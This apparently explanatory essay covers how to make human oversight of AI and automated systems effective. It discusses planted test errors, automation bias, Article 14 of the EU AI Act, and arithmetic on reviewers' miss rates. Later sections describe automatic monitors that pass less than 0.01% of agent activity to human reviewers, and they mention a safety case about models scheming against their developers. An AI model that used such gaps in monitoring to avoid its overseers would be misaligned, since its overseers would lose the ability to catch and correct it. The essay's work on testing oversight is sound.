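Airport baggage screeners seldom see a real weapon, so many X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of passengers' bags. Soon after the screener makes a decision, the machine reveals that the weapon's image was inserted. This gives screeners regular practice and feedback, and lets their employer measure how many of the inserted weapons they miss.

In a laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets in a simulated baggage-screening task. Most failed, but short periods of practice with common targets and full feedback worked. People continued to miss fewer targets after these became rare again and the feedback stopped. Evidence from airports is less conclusive, because real bombs are too rare to show whether screeners have become better at finding them.

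Bainbridge rejected a similar remedy for operators who watch automatic systems. She wrote that it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often on purpose, because "the operator will then not trust the system". Her objection applies less to screening, because a planted knife gives the screener another target to find while the X-ray machine still works properly. If engineers make a controller fail, it really is less reliable, and operators are right to trust it less. They may then waste time checking it, or do its work themselves.

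Reichenbach and colleagues found some support for Bainbridge's prediction. A single early failure sharply reduced people's trust in the aid, and their trust recovered only slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses. People who had seen the failure checked 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for people who had seen none, without taking significantly longer. Lower trust led to better decisions in that experiment, but it would have been harmful if people had stopped using a good aid.

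An organisation could plant a flaw in an AI agent's code to test the person reviewing it. If the organisation tells the reviewer about the flaw soon afterwards and leaves it out of the agent's reliability figures, the reviewer learns how well they are checking. If nobody tells the reviewer, they will conclude that the agent makes more errors than it does, as Bainbridge feared.

Planted cases take up reviewers' time, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. The organisation also has to make sure that a planted flaw can't cause harm if a reviewer misses it. Anthropic's study, in which testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, used a planted case in each session. It shows that the method can be informative as a measurement, but it didn't test whether regular planting would make people more careful.

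### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and border control. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

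The evidence gives little reason to think that awareness is enough. Bahner and colleagues warned all their students that the aid could fail, and 80% of those who received only the warning missed the first fault that the aid didn't report. A company could meet the awareness requirement with a short presentation, but letting its staff practise with real failures would work much better. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but does not specify the content of the training. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

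Article 14 has stricter rules for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The separation matters because a second check adds little if it isn't independent.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) suggests what this rule might achieve. Untrained people caught about 80% of the false matches that face-recognition software made at its strictest setting. But they were only moderately good at telling false matches from correct ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. In the standard model of signal detection, those figures imply that they would also reject about 44% of correct matches.

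If two such reviewers were fully independent, both would confirm a false match only 4% of the time:

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

But both would confirm a correct match only about a third of the time:

0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 0.31

The rule would therefore protect people from false accusations but discard most correct matches. Trained reviewers should avoid both errors more often, and dependence between reviewers would raise both figures.

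The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 is law in December 2026, but providers don't yet have to comply with it.

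### Measuring how well people review

Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. Several recent proposals would have organisations measure this share instead of assuming that a reviewer makes a system safe. One of them, *VITAL*, a framework for AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), states that "human oversight is a control requiring validation." It considers oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm.

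An agent might rank hospitals for a clinical trial after losing the data on which ones have room for more patients. The ranking could look reasonable to a reviewer who sees only the final list. To test the review process, an organisation could deliberately remove these data and see whether the reviewer notices. Burugupalli and colleagues developed their framework from 113 sources and 18 expert interviews and applied it to four worked examples, but they have not yet shown that organisations using it catch more errors.

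Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme against its developers. According to outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the argument relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what the overseers would do.

An organisation could measure its reviewers' miss rate as follows. The first two steps come from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI judgement in science.

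1. Choose finished work and establish the correct answer independently.
2. Put one known error into some of the items, and leave the others correct.
3. Mix both kinds into the reviewers' normal work, with the usual tools and time limits.
4. Record which errors they catch, which correct items they reject and how long they take.
5. Reveal each planted error soon after the decision, and block it from being used.

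The correct items matter because someone who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly argues that a high correction rate in real work doesn't necessarily mean good oversight.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss errors. If they miss 10 of 50 planted errors, their measured miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. If they miss 40 of 200, the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%. Few organisations could plant 200 errors for each reviewer, so they would learn more about the review process as a whole than about individual reviewers.

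The miss rate also allows a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and find 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, so 10 escaped:

40 ÷ 0.8 = 50

Planted errors show what share of real errors reviewers catch only if both are equally hard to find. If reviewers caught 40 real errors but that was only half of them, another 40 escaped. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that planted errors test only whether reviewers can detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Real errors can also become harder to find. In the face-recognition study, stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to detect. An organisation that keeps planting the same errors while its AI system improves may therefore overestimate its reviewers' detection rate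 more each year.

Testing reviewers on the cases they see is not enough if most cases never reach them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that dedicated human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of AI agent activity, because automatic monitors decide what to pass on. It proposes planting flaws across all of the agents' activity and measuring the share that neither the monitors nor the people catch. Suppose the monitors miss 20% of the flaws and the reviewers miss 15% of those passed on to them:

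0.20 + (0.80 × 0.15) = 0.32

About a third of the flaws get through, although the reviewers miss only 15% of those they see. Even perfect reviewers would let 20% through, so this organisation should probably improve its monitors first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* found that no one had yet published such a test of the reviewers behind these monitors. It also proposes measuring how long it takes to flag a harmful action, review it and repair the damage, since a reviewer who catches every flaw a week late may not prevent much harm.

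Measurement can also show when people no longer need to review a task. An organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below a chosen limit if it makes enough independent checks and finds no errors. *Counting the Bandages* gives the number needed as about three divided by the limit, so a limit of 1% requires about 300 checks and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. The count applies only to the system and kind of task checked, so an organisation that installs a new model should start again.
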